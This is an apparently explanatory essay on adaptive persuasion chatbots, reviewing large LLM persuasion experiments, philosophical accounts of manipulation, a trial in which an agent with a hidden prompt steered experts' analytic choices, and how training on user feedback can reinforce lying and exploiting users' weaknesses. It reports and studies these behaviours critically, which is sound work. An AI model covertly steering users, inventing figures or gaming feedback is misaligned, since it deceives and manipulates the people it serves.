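An adaptive system's logs can misrepresent how well each appeal works, because the system chooses strategies in response to the user. If a selector reserves one appeal for difficult users and uses another mainly on people who are about to agree, its logs will show many failures for the first and many successes for the second. If designers retrain the selector on those logs without correcting for the differences between users, it may drop a useful appeal and keep a useless one.

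### What randomising on each turn would show

Suppose the chatbot in the example had tossed a coin to decide whether to use guilt. On average, it would have used guilt on 50 receptive users, 35 of whom would have donated, and 50 resistant users, 10 of whom would have donated. The donation rate would have been 45% both for these users and for the rest, so the false effect would disappear. Nobody would need to measure resistance, because a coin toss doesn't depend on it.

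For a system that chooses on every turn, the researchers would have to randomise on every turn as well:

1. Before each reply, the system lists the strategies that would be acceptable at that point. An appeal that nobody should use is not on the list.
2. It draws one at random and records the probability of each.
3. It records what the user had said before the draw, the next reaction and the final outcome.
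4. The researchers compare turns on which the system drew different strategies after similar messages from users.

An experiment that draws the strategy at random on each turn is often called a micro-randomised trial. Earlier turns still affect how the user feels, but they don't affect the draw, so users who get evidence on turn five are, on average, as resistant as those who get a story. If the system draws some strategies more often than others, the researchers can correct for this by weighting each turn by one divided by the probability of the strategy drawn.

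For a selector, the most important thing to test is whether the better strategy depends on the user's last message. Choosing on each turn could help if evidence works better after a doubt and reassurance works better after a worry. If evidence works better after both, a fixed instruction to use evidence would be enough. A trial can estimate the average effect of one choice, given the mix of strategies before and after it, but even a large trial can't test every possible order, because two strategies over ten turns already make 1,024 sequences.

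### Eight strategies in a large experiment

The largest randomised study of persuasion strategies assigned them once per conversation, which removes the confounding but can't show the effect of choosing a strategy on a particular turn. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. In each conversation, one of 19 language models tried to persuade a participant of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two turns and had to stop after ten, and conversations averaged seven turns over nine minutes.

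The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt just told it to be as persuasive as it could. People who talked to the model under this prompt ended up 8.34 percentage points closer to its position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how the other prompts compared and the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation in the third experiment.

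| Prompt | What it told the model to do | Effect compared with basic (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Give facts and evidence, especially new ones | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Switch freely between all the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
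| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell people's personal experiences | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the issue to the person's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved people by 10.60 points in total, 27% more than the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were significantly worse than giving the model no strategy. Deep canvassing comes from long doorstep conversations, and in a chat of about seven turns, the time spent listening probably left less room for arguments.

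Hackenburg and colleagues think that the number of claims explains much of the pattern. Each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.30 points. The norms prompt was an exception in the third experiment. It produced almost as many claims as the debate prompt but did slightly worse than the basic prompt, which produced about a third as many. So the content of the claims also seems to matter, and facts about what other people think may be less convincing than facts about the issue.

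None of the prompts in the table was a pure emotional appeal, so the table can't show whether logical appeals beat emotional ones. The information prompt was close to a logical appeal. Its instructions, given in the supplement from Hackenburg and colleagues, were to build "a logical case rather than using emotional appeals". The storytelling prompt was the closest to an emotional appeal, but it called for relevant facts as well as a sympathetic story with emotional details. Storytelling did no worse than the basic prompt. The experiment therefore shows that prompting for facts beat prompting for stories by about 2.3 points, but it did not test appeals to fear, guilt or hope.

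The storytelling prompt also told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online. A language model would have to make that person up, so an honest charity chatbot couldn't use the prompt as written. The chatbot could instead tell the true story of someone the charity had helped, but that might work better or worse.

The mega prompt is the most relevant to an adaptive system. It described the six other strategies and told the model to switch between them depending on which was most persuasive. This worked better than the basic prompt but was about 0.9 points less effective than telling the model to provide information throughout, so letting a model judge when to switch apparently loses some of the benefit of the best single strategy. A trained selector might do better, and the researchers didn't control which strategy the model used on any given turn.

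### Adapting to the person

An adaptive system is useful only if different people, or the same person at different moments, respond best to different messages. The experiments tested for differences between people by giving some of the models information about the participant. In the first experiment, these models received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In later experiments, the researchers added details such as age, education and political party, and used the information in training as well as in prompts.

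On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval: 0.22 to 0.64) to a baseline of 8.5, and no personalisation method added more than one point. The information prompt added about five times as much as the personalisation average. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect of personalisation as support for theories in which people respond to messages in broadly similar ways.

This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to match appeals to profiles, but its implications for a system that responds to reactions are less clear. All the models could see the conversation so far, so even those without a profile could answer participants' objections. The 0.43 points are the additional effect of giving a model a profile.

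Conversation made a much larger difference. GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points with a single 200-word message and by about 9 points in conversation. Much of this gain may come from the model's ability to respond to people, but a conversation also contains more text and takes more time, and the experiment didn't separate these effects.

### Choosing among candidate replies on every turn

One part of the study did involve a fresh choice on every turn. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. Given a conversation so far and a candidate reply, it predicts how persuasive the reply will be. The system then works as follows:

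1. The user sends a message.
2. The language model writes several candidate replies (12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third).
3. The reward model scores each one.
4. The user sees only the reply with the highest score.

In symbols, the system sends

$$r^\ast = \underset{i=1,\dots,k}{\arg\max}\; R(h, r_i),$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the candidates and $R$ is the reward model's score. The language model itself doesn't change.

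Choosing among candidate replies raised the average effect of two open Llama models by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, went from 5.9 to 9.0 points and caught up with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the same two models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. With commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, choosing among candidates added an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suspect that these models write much the same reply each time, so there is less to choose from.

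This is good evidence that choosing a reply afresh on every turn can make a system more persuasive, because participants were randomly assigned to the reward model or the plain one. But all the candidates on a given turn followed the same strategy prompt, so the reward model could choose among logical appeals but couldn't switch from a logical appeal to a story. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing across prompts would work even better, but they didn't test it.

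It is also unclear whether the reward model picked replies that suited the particular user or ones that would have persuaded anybody. The chosen replies contained 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, which, at 0.30 points per claim, would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. To test whether the rest came from adapting to the user, researchers could show the reward model only the candidate reply, without the conversation. If it still produced most of the gain, the system would be selecting for generally persuasive writing.

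### The loss of accuracy

The most persuasive systems also got more facts wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). It rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than inaccurate. The information prompt lowered this figure for the most persuasive models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.

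The next table shows how other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the reply (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama to invent evidence, compared with the information prompt | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

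The last row suggests that false claims don't themselves persuade people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped after accounting for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of ones it can state accurately.

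Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages across all the conditions they tested were 9.4 points and 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. In the charity example, a selector that has learned to answer doubts with as many figures as possible might well start to invent some. A designer who rewards persuasion should therefore measure accuracy separately, because the donation rate doesn't show whether the figures are true.

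### The information prompt on newer models

The advantage of the information prompt may not carry over to every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, four models argued for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants or against a higher US minimum wage. The researchers told each model either simply to persuade or to follow exactly the same information prompt as in the earlier study. They measured how much each version raised the share of people who took the model's side:

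| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 points | 15.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 points | 12.7 points |

Overall, the information prompt made no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that its effect depends on the model, and that it makes Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT much less so. In this first experiment, only the drop for GPT-4.1 is convincing. The small gains for the other three models could easily be chance, because each figure in the table has a standard error of 1.1 or 1.2 points.

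The gain may be missing because recent models already rely on facts without being told to. Poungpeth and colleagues found logical appeals in over two thirds of replies from models that had no instruction to persuade. But that doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 got worse. A test on two issues is also much narrower than one on 707. The safest conclusion for developers is that a prompt that worked with one model needs testing again with the next.

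### AI against expert human persuaders

If skill in choosing the right appeal at the right moment mattered most, experienced human persuaders should be hard to beat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, the AI always used the information strategy, and human persuaders argued for the same positions on UK policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

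The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for another eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages with more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive than before (+1.0 points, 95% interval −0.5 to +2.5). The AI still led by 4.1 points.

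In the same experiment, another version of the AI had to write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending them, as the debaters did. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second. With them, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval: −1.7 to +1.6), and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and these ratings dropped by nearly twice as much as ratings of feeling understood.

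The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say, and there is no sign that it chose its appeals better than the debaters did. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and people mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was giving them false information. But the experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. A very fast, long reply might persuade partly because the reader has no time to think of objections.

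The human persuaders also reported that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This comparison has the same weakness as the guilt figures, because persuaders may have used stories with the people who were hardest to convince.

The fourth experiment is closer to the charity example. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI followed a prompt to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which is close to what the doubtful user in the opening example asked for.

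No group heard an emotional appeal from the same AI, so this experiment doesn't show that facts were the best choice. People rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including arousing emotion. The largest gaps were for helping people plan how to give and for building up their commitment step by step. The researchers note that people who feel convinced may give higher ratings for everything. But a model instructed to provide information may also use other appeals, and an assessor can check this only by reading its replies.

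Changing opinions and raising donations may also call for different strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were good at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to take political action. The effects also faded, so a selector that learns only from what people do right after a conversation is learning from responses that mostly don't last. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants donated.

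### Logical appeals and personal stories

A smaller study suggests that stories may be better than facts at seeming persuasive. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people considered a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a statement against their own view. The other two groups debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, and in one of these the model also had personal information about the participants.

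GPT-4.1 then labelled the chatbot's messages with the ten strategies from PersuasionForGood. The table covers only the 73 people who changed their opinion by the end. The middle column gives how often people's next message showed a change in their position, and the last column gives how often they marked the chatbot's message as persuasive.

| Chatbot's strategy | Followed by a change | Rated persuasive |
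|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 50% | 34% |
| Task-related inquiry (asking for opinions) | 45% | 31% |
| Source-related inquiry (asking about organisations) | 83% | not stated |
| Personal story | not stated | 50%, the highest |

These figures can't show which strategy works best. The researchers left out everyone whose opinion stayed the same, which removed most of the failures. They also counted changes in either direction, so a person who moved further from the chatbot's position was included. And because the chatbot chose its strategies in response to what people said, differences in the results may reflect the people rather than the strategies.

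Jiang and colleagues describe messages in which the chatbot's personal stories built on experiences the user had already mentioned. One person marked such a message as persuasive and then argued even more firmly for their original view. People may like having their experience taken seriously without changing their minds, so a selector rewarded for "persuasive" ratings could learn to repeat users' stories back to them.

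Overall, debating the standard chatbot did not clearly change people's opinions more than reading the statement did. On a five-point scale, ratings shifted by an average of 0.87 points after the debate and 0.75 after reading, a difference well within chance. This result mostly reflects the small size of the study and does not contradict the larger experiments. The standard error of the comparison was 0.17 points, or about 4% of the length of the scale. In the experiments with 76,977 people, conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 3% of the scale more than a written message did, and a study this small would probably miss a difference of that size.

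The chatbot's stated position shifted more than people's did, by an average of 1.19 points, or 1.48 when it had personal information, mostly towards the user's side. A charity chatbot that adapts to its users could drift in the same way and end up agreeing with a sceptical donor that giving is pointless. Anyone testing a strategy should therefore check that the model is still arguing for the original goal by the last turn. Otherwise, they may conclude that the strategy failed when the model had stopped using it.

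### The missing test of switching

None of these studies isolates the gain from switching strategy between turns. The mega prompt comes closest because it told the model to switch, but it also gave the model a much longer list of instructions than the other prompts did. If it had performed best, it would have been unclear whether the cause was the switching or just the greater variety of arguments.

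A direct test would need at least three groups of users:

- In the first, the selector chooses a strategy on every turn based on the user's reactions.
- In the second, each user gets the sequence of strategies that the selector chose for somebody else.
- In the third, the system uses the best single strategy throughout. On current evidence, this would often be giving information.

The first two groups get the same strategies equally often, with the same number of switches. They differ only in whether the choices depend on the user's reactions, so a gap between their results would show the effect of adapting to them. If both did equally well and beat the third group, the variety of strategies would explain the advantage, and the designer could replace the selector with a random draw. If the third group did best, the selector would be making results worse. All three groups should have the same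 language model and length limits, because longer replies could easily have a larger effect than the choice of strategy.

An experiment would need about 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain from switching appeals, and about 4,000 per group to detect a one-point gain. If switching helped only as much as personalisation did, the experiment would need nearly 22,000 per group. The samples must be this large because final ratings vary by about 16 points among people who started with the same opinion, as the standard errors in the study of eight prompts imply.

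## Telling persuasion from manipulation

An experiment of that size could show whether switching appeals makes a chatbot more persuasive, but not whether the chatbot persuades people fairly. An assessor has to judge that separately, and defining manipulation as bypassing or impairing reasoning doesn't settle the difficult cases. Suppose the charity chatbot makes a donor feel guilty, and the donor notices the guilt, thinks it over and gives anyway. It isn't obvious that the chatbot bypassed or impaired the donor's reasoning.

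### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews philosophers' attempts to define manipulation more precisely. One definition is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this means changing what someone does without any thought on their part, as subliminal advertising is supposed to work. That would exclude guilt trips and nagging, which work on people who are thinking about the decision. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which would include dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking. Some philosophers instead define manipulation by the damage it does to reasoning. For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. An assessor still has to decide which reasons count, since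 a user's interests, current wishes and moral duties can conflict.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. When a chatbot chooses a strategy each turn, the donor knows that it is seeking a donation, but not that it has classed them as worried or is following a hidden instruction to start with reassurance.

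Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because manipulation is often obvious. In one example, taken from Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York keeps telling her how frightened her parents will be. Janice can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, an expert in targeted advertising recognises why she keeps seeing adverts for baby products as she nears thirty, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also points out that, oddly, influence would stop being manipulation under this definition once the target spotted it, which would shift responsibility to users to stay alert. Telling users that the chatbot adapts its appeals would therefore remove some of the secrecy without necessarily making the appeals acceptable.

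*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) starts from the everyday wrongs that people do to friends and relatives. On Noggle's account, a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. An assessor reading a transcript can therefore check what a reply is likely to make the user believe, notice and feel, and whether the facts justify it.

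The account has two weaknesses. First, it originally left out nagging, which can wear people down without giving them a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle has since extended it to cover such pressure, on the grounds that giving in against one's own better judgement is also a mistake. Second, the 1996 version judges what is faulty by the influencer's own standards, so Janice's father wouldn't be manipulating her, because he thinks she ought to feel guilty. Jason Hanna and others use an objective standard instead, which seems better for software because it is hard to say what a selector regards as an appropriate feeling.

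Klenk proposes that manipulators are indifferent to reasons. They use some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals to that person any reasons for it. They would have used the same method "even if it did not reveal your reasons". They don't have to lie or hide anything. Klenk first called this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word wrongly suggested manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care.

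Klenk accepts the objection that this account covers a great deal of ordinary selling, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. Parents, for example, often get small children to do things without explaining why. On this account, finding that a system manipulates doesn't yet show that anyone should stop it.

An assessor doesn't have to choose one winner. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that makes people suspicious and ask whether that feature is a problem. Each account directs attention to a different feature, and the evidence for each is in a different place:

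| Account | Question to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired reasoning | Can the user still weigh the choice after this reply? | Transcripts, including how often the system repeats its request |
| Hidden influence | Could the user easily find out how the system is steering them? | The hidden prompt, and what the interface tells users |
| Faulty mental state | Do the facts justify what the reply leads the user to believe and feel? | Transcripts, checked against the facts, including omitted ones |
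| Indifference to reasons | Would the system have used this appeal if it gave the user no reason to agree? | The reward, the list of permitted strategies and tests of the selector |

### Process harm and outcome harm

These accounts concern how a system influences people, not what happens to them afterwards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm, building on a 2024 classification by El-Sayed and colleagues. Process harm is the wrong done by the way someone is influenced. All manipulation involves it, because manipulation doesn't respect the person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person.

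Suppose the charity chatbot invents a figure for the number of children it has fed. If the user doesn't believe it, there is process harm but no outcome harm. The same may be true if the user believes it and gives a few cents they can spare. If the user has just lost their job and gives away money they need for rent, there are both kinds of harm. An honest appeal could also lead that user to give too much. Akbulut and colleagues leave harm from honest persuasion outside their framework, but designers still have to watch for it.

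Developers can measure process harm before release, when they can observe what a model does but not how its users' lives turn out. Process harm can also occur when a user ends up better off, so that outcome alone is not enough to defend the manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Many think a good enough outcome can justify it. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On a common view, there is still a moral reason against the manipulation, so the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work.

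### Fitting emotions and misleading facts

Logical appeals can't simply be classed as persuasion and emotional appeals as manipulation, so an assessor can't tell the two apart from the selector's log alone. An emotion can help someone see their situation accurately. If a wildfire is approaching a house, fear is appropriate and directs the resident's attention to what matters most. An operator who kept the resident calm by playing down the danger would damage their reasoning more than one who frightened them with an accurate account of it. Even a vivid image of a crash that tells drivers nothing new about texting at the wheel isn't obviously manipulative.

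True statements can mislead. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Some philosophers argue that choosing the more effective wording can't be manipulation, since a doctor has to put it one way or the other. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse someone who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a chatbot has to mention something first, but this doesn't justify choosing the order purely by what gets people to agree.

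Selective use of facts is harder to notice when a chatbot presents many of them. Suppose a charity has run 20 projects, of which 12 met their targets and 8 failed. A chatbot accurately describes the 12 successes and never mentions the failures. Every claim would pass a fact-check, but a user who knew nothing else would probably conclude that the charity almost always succeeds, when its success rate is 60%. A model told to argue from facts can easily make more claims than a user could check while chatting. An assessor should therefore ask what the system left out and whether the missing facts would have changed the user's mind.

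### Whether choosing what works is manipulative in itself

A critic of per-turn selection could accept all this and still argue that the method manipulates people, even if the system never misleads anyone. The argument uses Klenk's account:

1. The selector picks whichever strategy it expects to work.
2. A strategy can work without giving the user a reason to agree.
3. So the selector is indifferent to whether its choices reveal reasons.
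4. Influencing people with that kind of indifference is manipulation.
5. So the system manipulates its users, even when everything it tells them is true.

A selector trained only on success picks whatever works. This is less clearly true of a language model prompted to work out what is troubling the user and address it. That prompt ties the choice of strategy to the user's concern, though the model may not follow the prompt consistently.

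A strategy can also work without giving a reason. A compliment or a fourth request may get a yes from someone who has learned nothing new about the charity. Facts did best in the large experiments, so a selector that picks whatever works might mostly give reasons. But the most persuasive systems in those experiments also made more false claims, so persuading people and informing them can conflict. Klenk judges a system by how it would behave when they do.

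The best defense of adapting to a user's reactions is that good doctors and teachers do it too. A teacher tries a diagram with one pupil and a story with another, and drops whatever isn't working. A doctor who sees that a patient is frightened slows down and explains the risks in a different order. Few people would call this alone manipulation. But a good teacher would consider a lesson a failure if a trick got the pupil to write down the right answer without understanding it, whereas a strategy selector rewarded for donations would get full reward if a trick got the user to donate. The comparison therefore supports adapting to the user, but not a reward that depends only on whether the user agreed.

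Doctors can fail the same test. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course but agrees to take it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. They regard this as manipulation, even though the doctor hasn't lied.

Another reply is to limit the selector to honest strategies. The charity chatbot could only cite the accounts, explain what a donation pays for, tell a true and typical story, answer an objection or ask an open question. The selector would still be indifferent to reasons, but this would matter much less because every strategy on the list would be informative. Klenk's test would then apply to the designer's choice of strategies, and a designer who excludes uninformative appeals, however well they work, isn't indifferent.

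This reply defeats the argument in its general form, but only for systems that keep to such a list, and a list alone isn't enough. A selector could still use honest strategies to mention 12 successes and leave out the failures. It could also give a new honest reason after each of three refusals, which would pressure the user even if every reason was good. A label like "credibility appeal" doesn't stop the language model from inventing a credential. The designer also needs rules for the conversation as a whole and checks on the wording of replies.

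The claim that indifference amounts to manipulation is also open to doubt. On Noggle's account, a true and relevant answer that leaves the donor with accurate beliefs isn't manipulative, however the system chose it. The encyclopedia describes Klenk's manipulator as negligent. A driver who never checks the mirrors is negligent even on trips where nobody is hurt, and similarly, a selector trained only on success may hold many conversations that wrong nobody. Its indifference is a good reason to demand safeguards, but it doesn't show that every user was manipulated.

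A system can manipulate people even if its designer means well. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI makes unwitting manipulation more likely. Klenk has questioned whether machines can aim to reveal reasons, since most AI systems at the time couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. That doubt is weaker now that language models can explain and assess arguments, but whether a particular system uses this ability depends on its training and instructions.

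An assessor can rerun software to find out what it would have done if an honest pitch had worked less well, which isn't possible with a salesperson. In a test copy of the selector, the assessor raises the predicted success of an empty appeal, such as a compliment, above that of the relevant evidence. If the selector switches to compliments, it is indifferent to reasons, though it can switch only if compliments are on its list of strategies.

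### Evacuation, guilt and loneliness

In an evacuation, the fire limits the time for thought, so an operator can be urgent without being manipulative, as long as the urgency matches the danger. The operator can persuade a sceptical resident by saying how fast the fire is moving, but claiming that the next street is burning when it isn't would be manipulation. The hardest case is a lie that might save a life, such as promising Mary that a unit is looking for her husband when none is. The example of the terrorist and the bomb suggests that such a lie could be justified if nothing else would work, but a selector has no way to determine that on its second or third turn. If a designer allows lies as a last resort, the system will probably use them much earlier.

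Guilt in fundraising is harder to judge because it isn't always out of place. The encyclopedia suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they prefer to do is seriously immoral. Someone who thinks well-off people have a duty to give could argue that a wealthy donor who refuses should feel some guilt. Even on that view, the user who has lost a job has done nothing wrong by keeping a few cents, so an appeal to guilt would make them feel guilty without reason. This is true even if the guilt trip is obvious, as it was to Janice. A chatbot usually knows too little about a user's circumstances to tell whether guilt is warranted, so the cautious rule is to leave it off the list of strategies.

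Suppose a sales agent infers from a customer's messages that they live alone and miss company. It becomes warmer, asks about their day and then offers an insurance policy. The agent may never say anything false, but its warmth is no reason to buy the policy, and it would have been just as warm whether or not the policy suited the customer. The customer also doesn't know what triggered the warmth. Joel Rudinow's definition of manipulation, which includes playing on a person's supposed weakness, fits this case better than a test for false statements does.

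Now suppose that the agent sells membership of a walking group. The customer mentions that the evenings are quiet, and the agent replies that the group meets on Tuesday evenings and that most members come alone. The customer's loneliness is a reason to join, and the agent uses it openly. Appealing to a detected feeling is manipulation if the feeling makes the customer easier to persuade but doesn't make the product more useful to them. An assessor could check for this by comparing conversations in which the system did and didn't detect loneliness. If the detection changes the tone and the number of requests but not the information or the recommended product, the system is probably exploiting the customer.

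### An honest case for a hidden preference

A system can also steer people with good arguments while hiding why it is making them. Anthropic tested how strong this effect can be in a trial published in October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who work with an AI agent keep the important decisions for themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy.

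The analysts had to estimate whether an advisory service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then advise the cooperative to expand the service or end it. They first made four decisions about method, each between two defensible options, such as measuring success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. Turner (2026) reproduces the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For every decision, including the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a hidden system prompt told the agent which option to favour, but also to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

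On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prior opinions offered limited protection, since analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, which could be due to chance. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion by steering the smaller choices that lead to it, without arguing strongly for the conclusion itself. An assessor who reviewed only the last turn of such a conversation would miss most of the influence.

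When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking users whether a system steered them is therefore an unreliable test.

The trial doesn't show that the analysts were wrong to follow the agent. Neither option was a mistake, and they may have followed it because they had little at stake in a fictional cooperative. They also had reason to trust it, since IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The results also don't show that an AI has more influence than a human colleague making the same case would have. The sample was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only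 after 17 participants had started, but a 72-point effect is too large for either fact to explain.

The four accounts disagree about whether the agent manipulated anyone. The agent gave the analysts real arguments, so it didn't obviously impair their reasoning. Its influence was hidden, which is enough to count as manipulation for Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether the analysts took the agent's advice to be its overall judgement of the evidence. If they did, they had a false belief, and the agent's influence probably relied on it. On Klenk's account, the answer is mixed, because a coin flip decided which side the agent argued, but the agent then looked for real reasons to support that side. Akbulut and colleagues treat transparent goals as part of rational persuasion, and the agent's goal was not transparent.

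The main fault seems to be the concealment. An analyst who knew about the coin would have had good reason to ask for the opposing case. A useful question for other systems is whether users would give an argument less weight if they learned why the system was making it. This problem can arise without anyone planting a preference, because a model may favour some options by default. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that many teams using the same model could reach a false consensus.

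IT之家 also reports that the researchers suggested two remedies. The agent could present the best arguments for both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Turner would instruct the agent to point out each such choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. A charity chatbot doesn't need to be so neutral, because people expect a fundraiser to argue for giving. But it does need to tell users whom it works for, and it should also disclose any instructions to favour one of the charity's programmes over another.

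## How training on user feedback can teach manipulation

A system can learn to manipulate people without being told to, because a reward for the user's approval or agreement doesn't depend on how the system obtained that response. Suppose the charity chatbot answers one doubter with the published accounts and another with an invented figure, and both donate. Both replies receive a reward of 1, so training reinforces both. If invented figures lead to donations slightly more often, the chatbot will gradually come to use them instead of the accounts.

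*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defines feedback gaming as getting positive feedback by harmful means, such as lying or exploiting a user's weakness. Training can reinforce this behavior even if the system has no plan and only occasionally produces such a reply by chance.

### What different systems could learn

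How far feedback gaming can go depends on which part of the system learns from the feedback.

A selector limited to a list of strategies can't invent new tactics, but it can learn when and on whom to use the ones it has. If the list includes guilt, the selector may learn to use it only on users who mention being lonely. It may also learn that people who want the conversation to end often agree when asked a third time. The designer wanted the selector to match appeals to people's concerns, but in these cases it would be exploiting their weaknesses. An assessor can at least find this pattern in the log.

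A reward model that ranks freely written replies can favour any tactic that appears in the language model's drafts, including tactics that nobody listed. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a false but impressive claim, and the reward model always scores these highest. With one draft per turn, 1% of replies contain such a claim, but with 20 drafts the share rises to $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$, even though the language model itself is unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured a loss of accuracy with their reward model, but it was much smaller.

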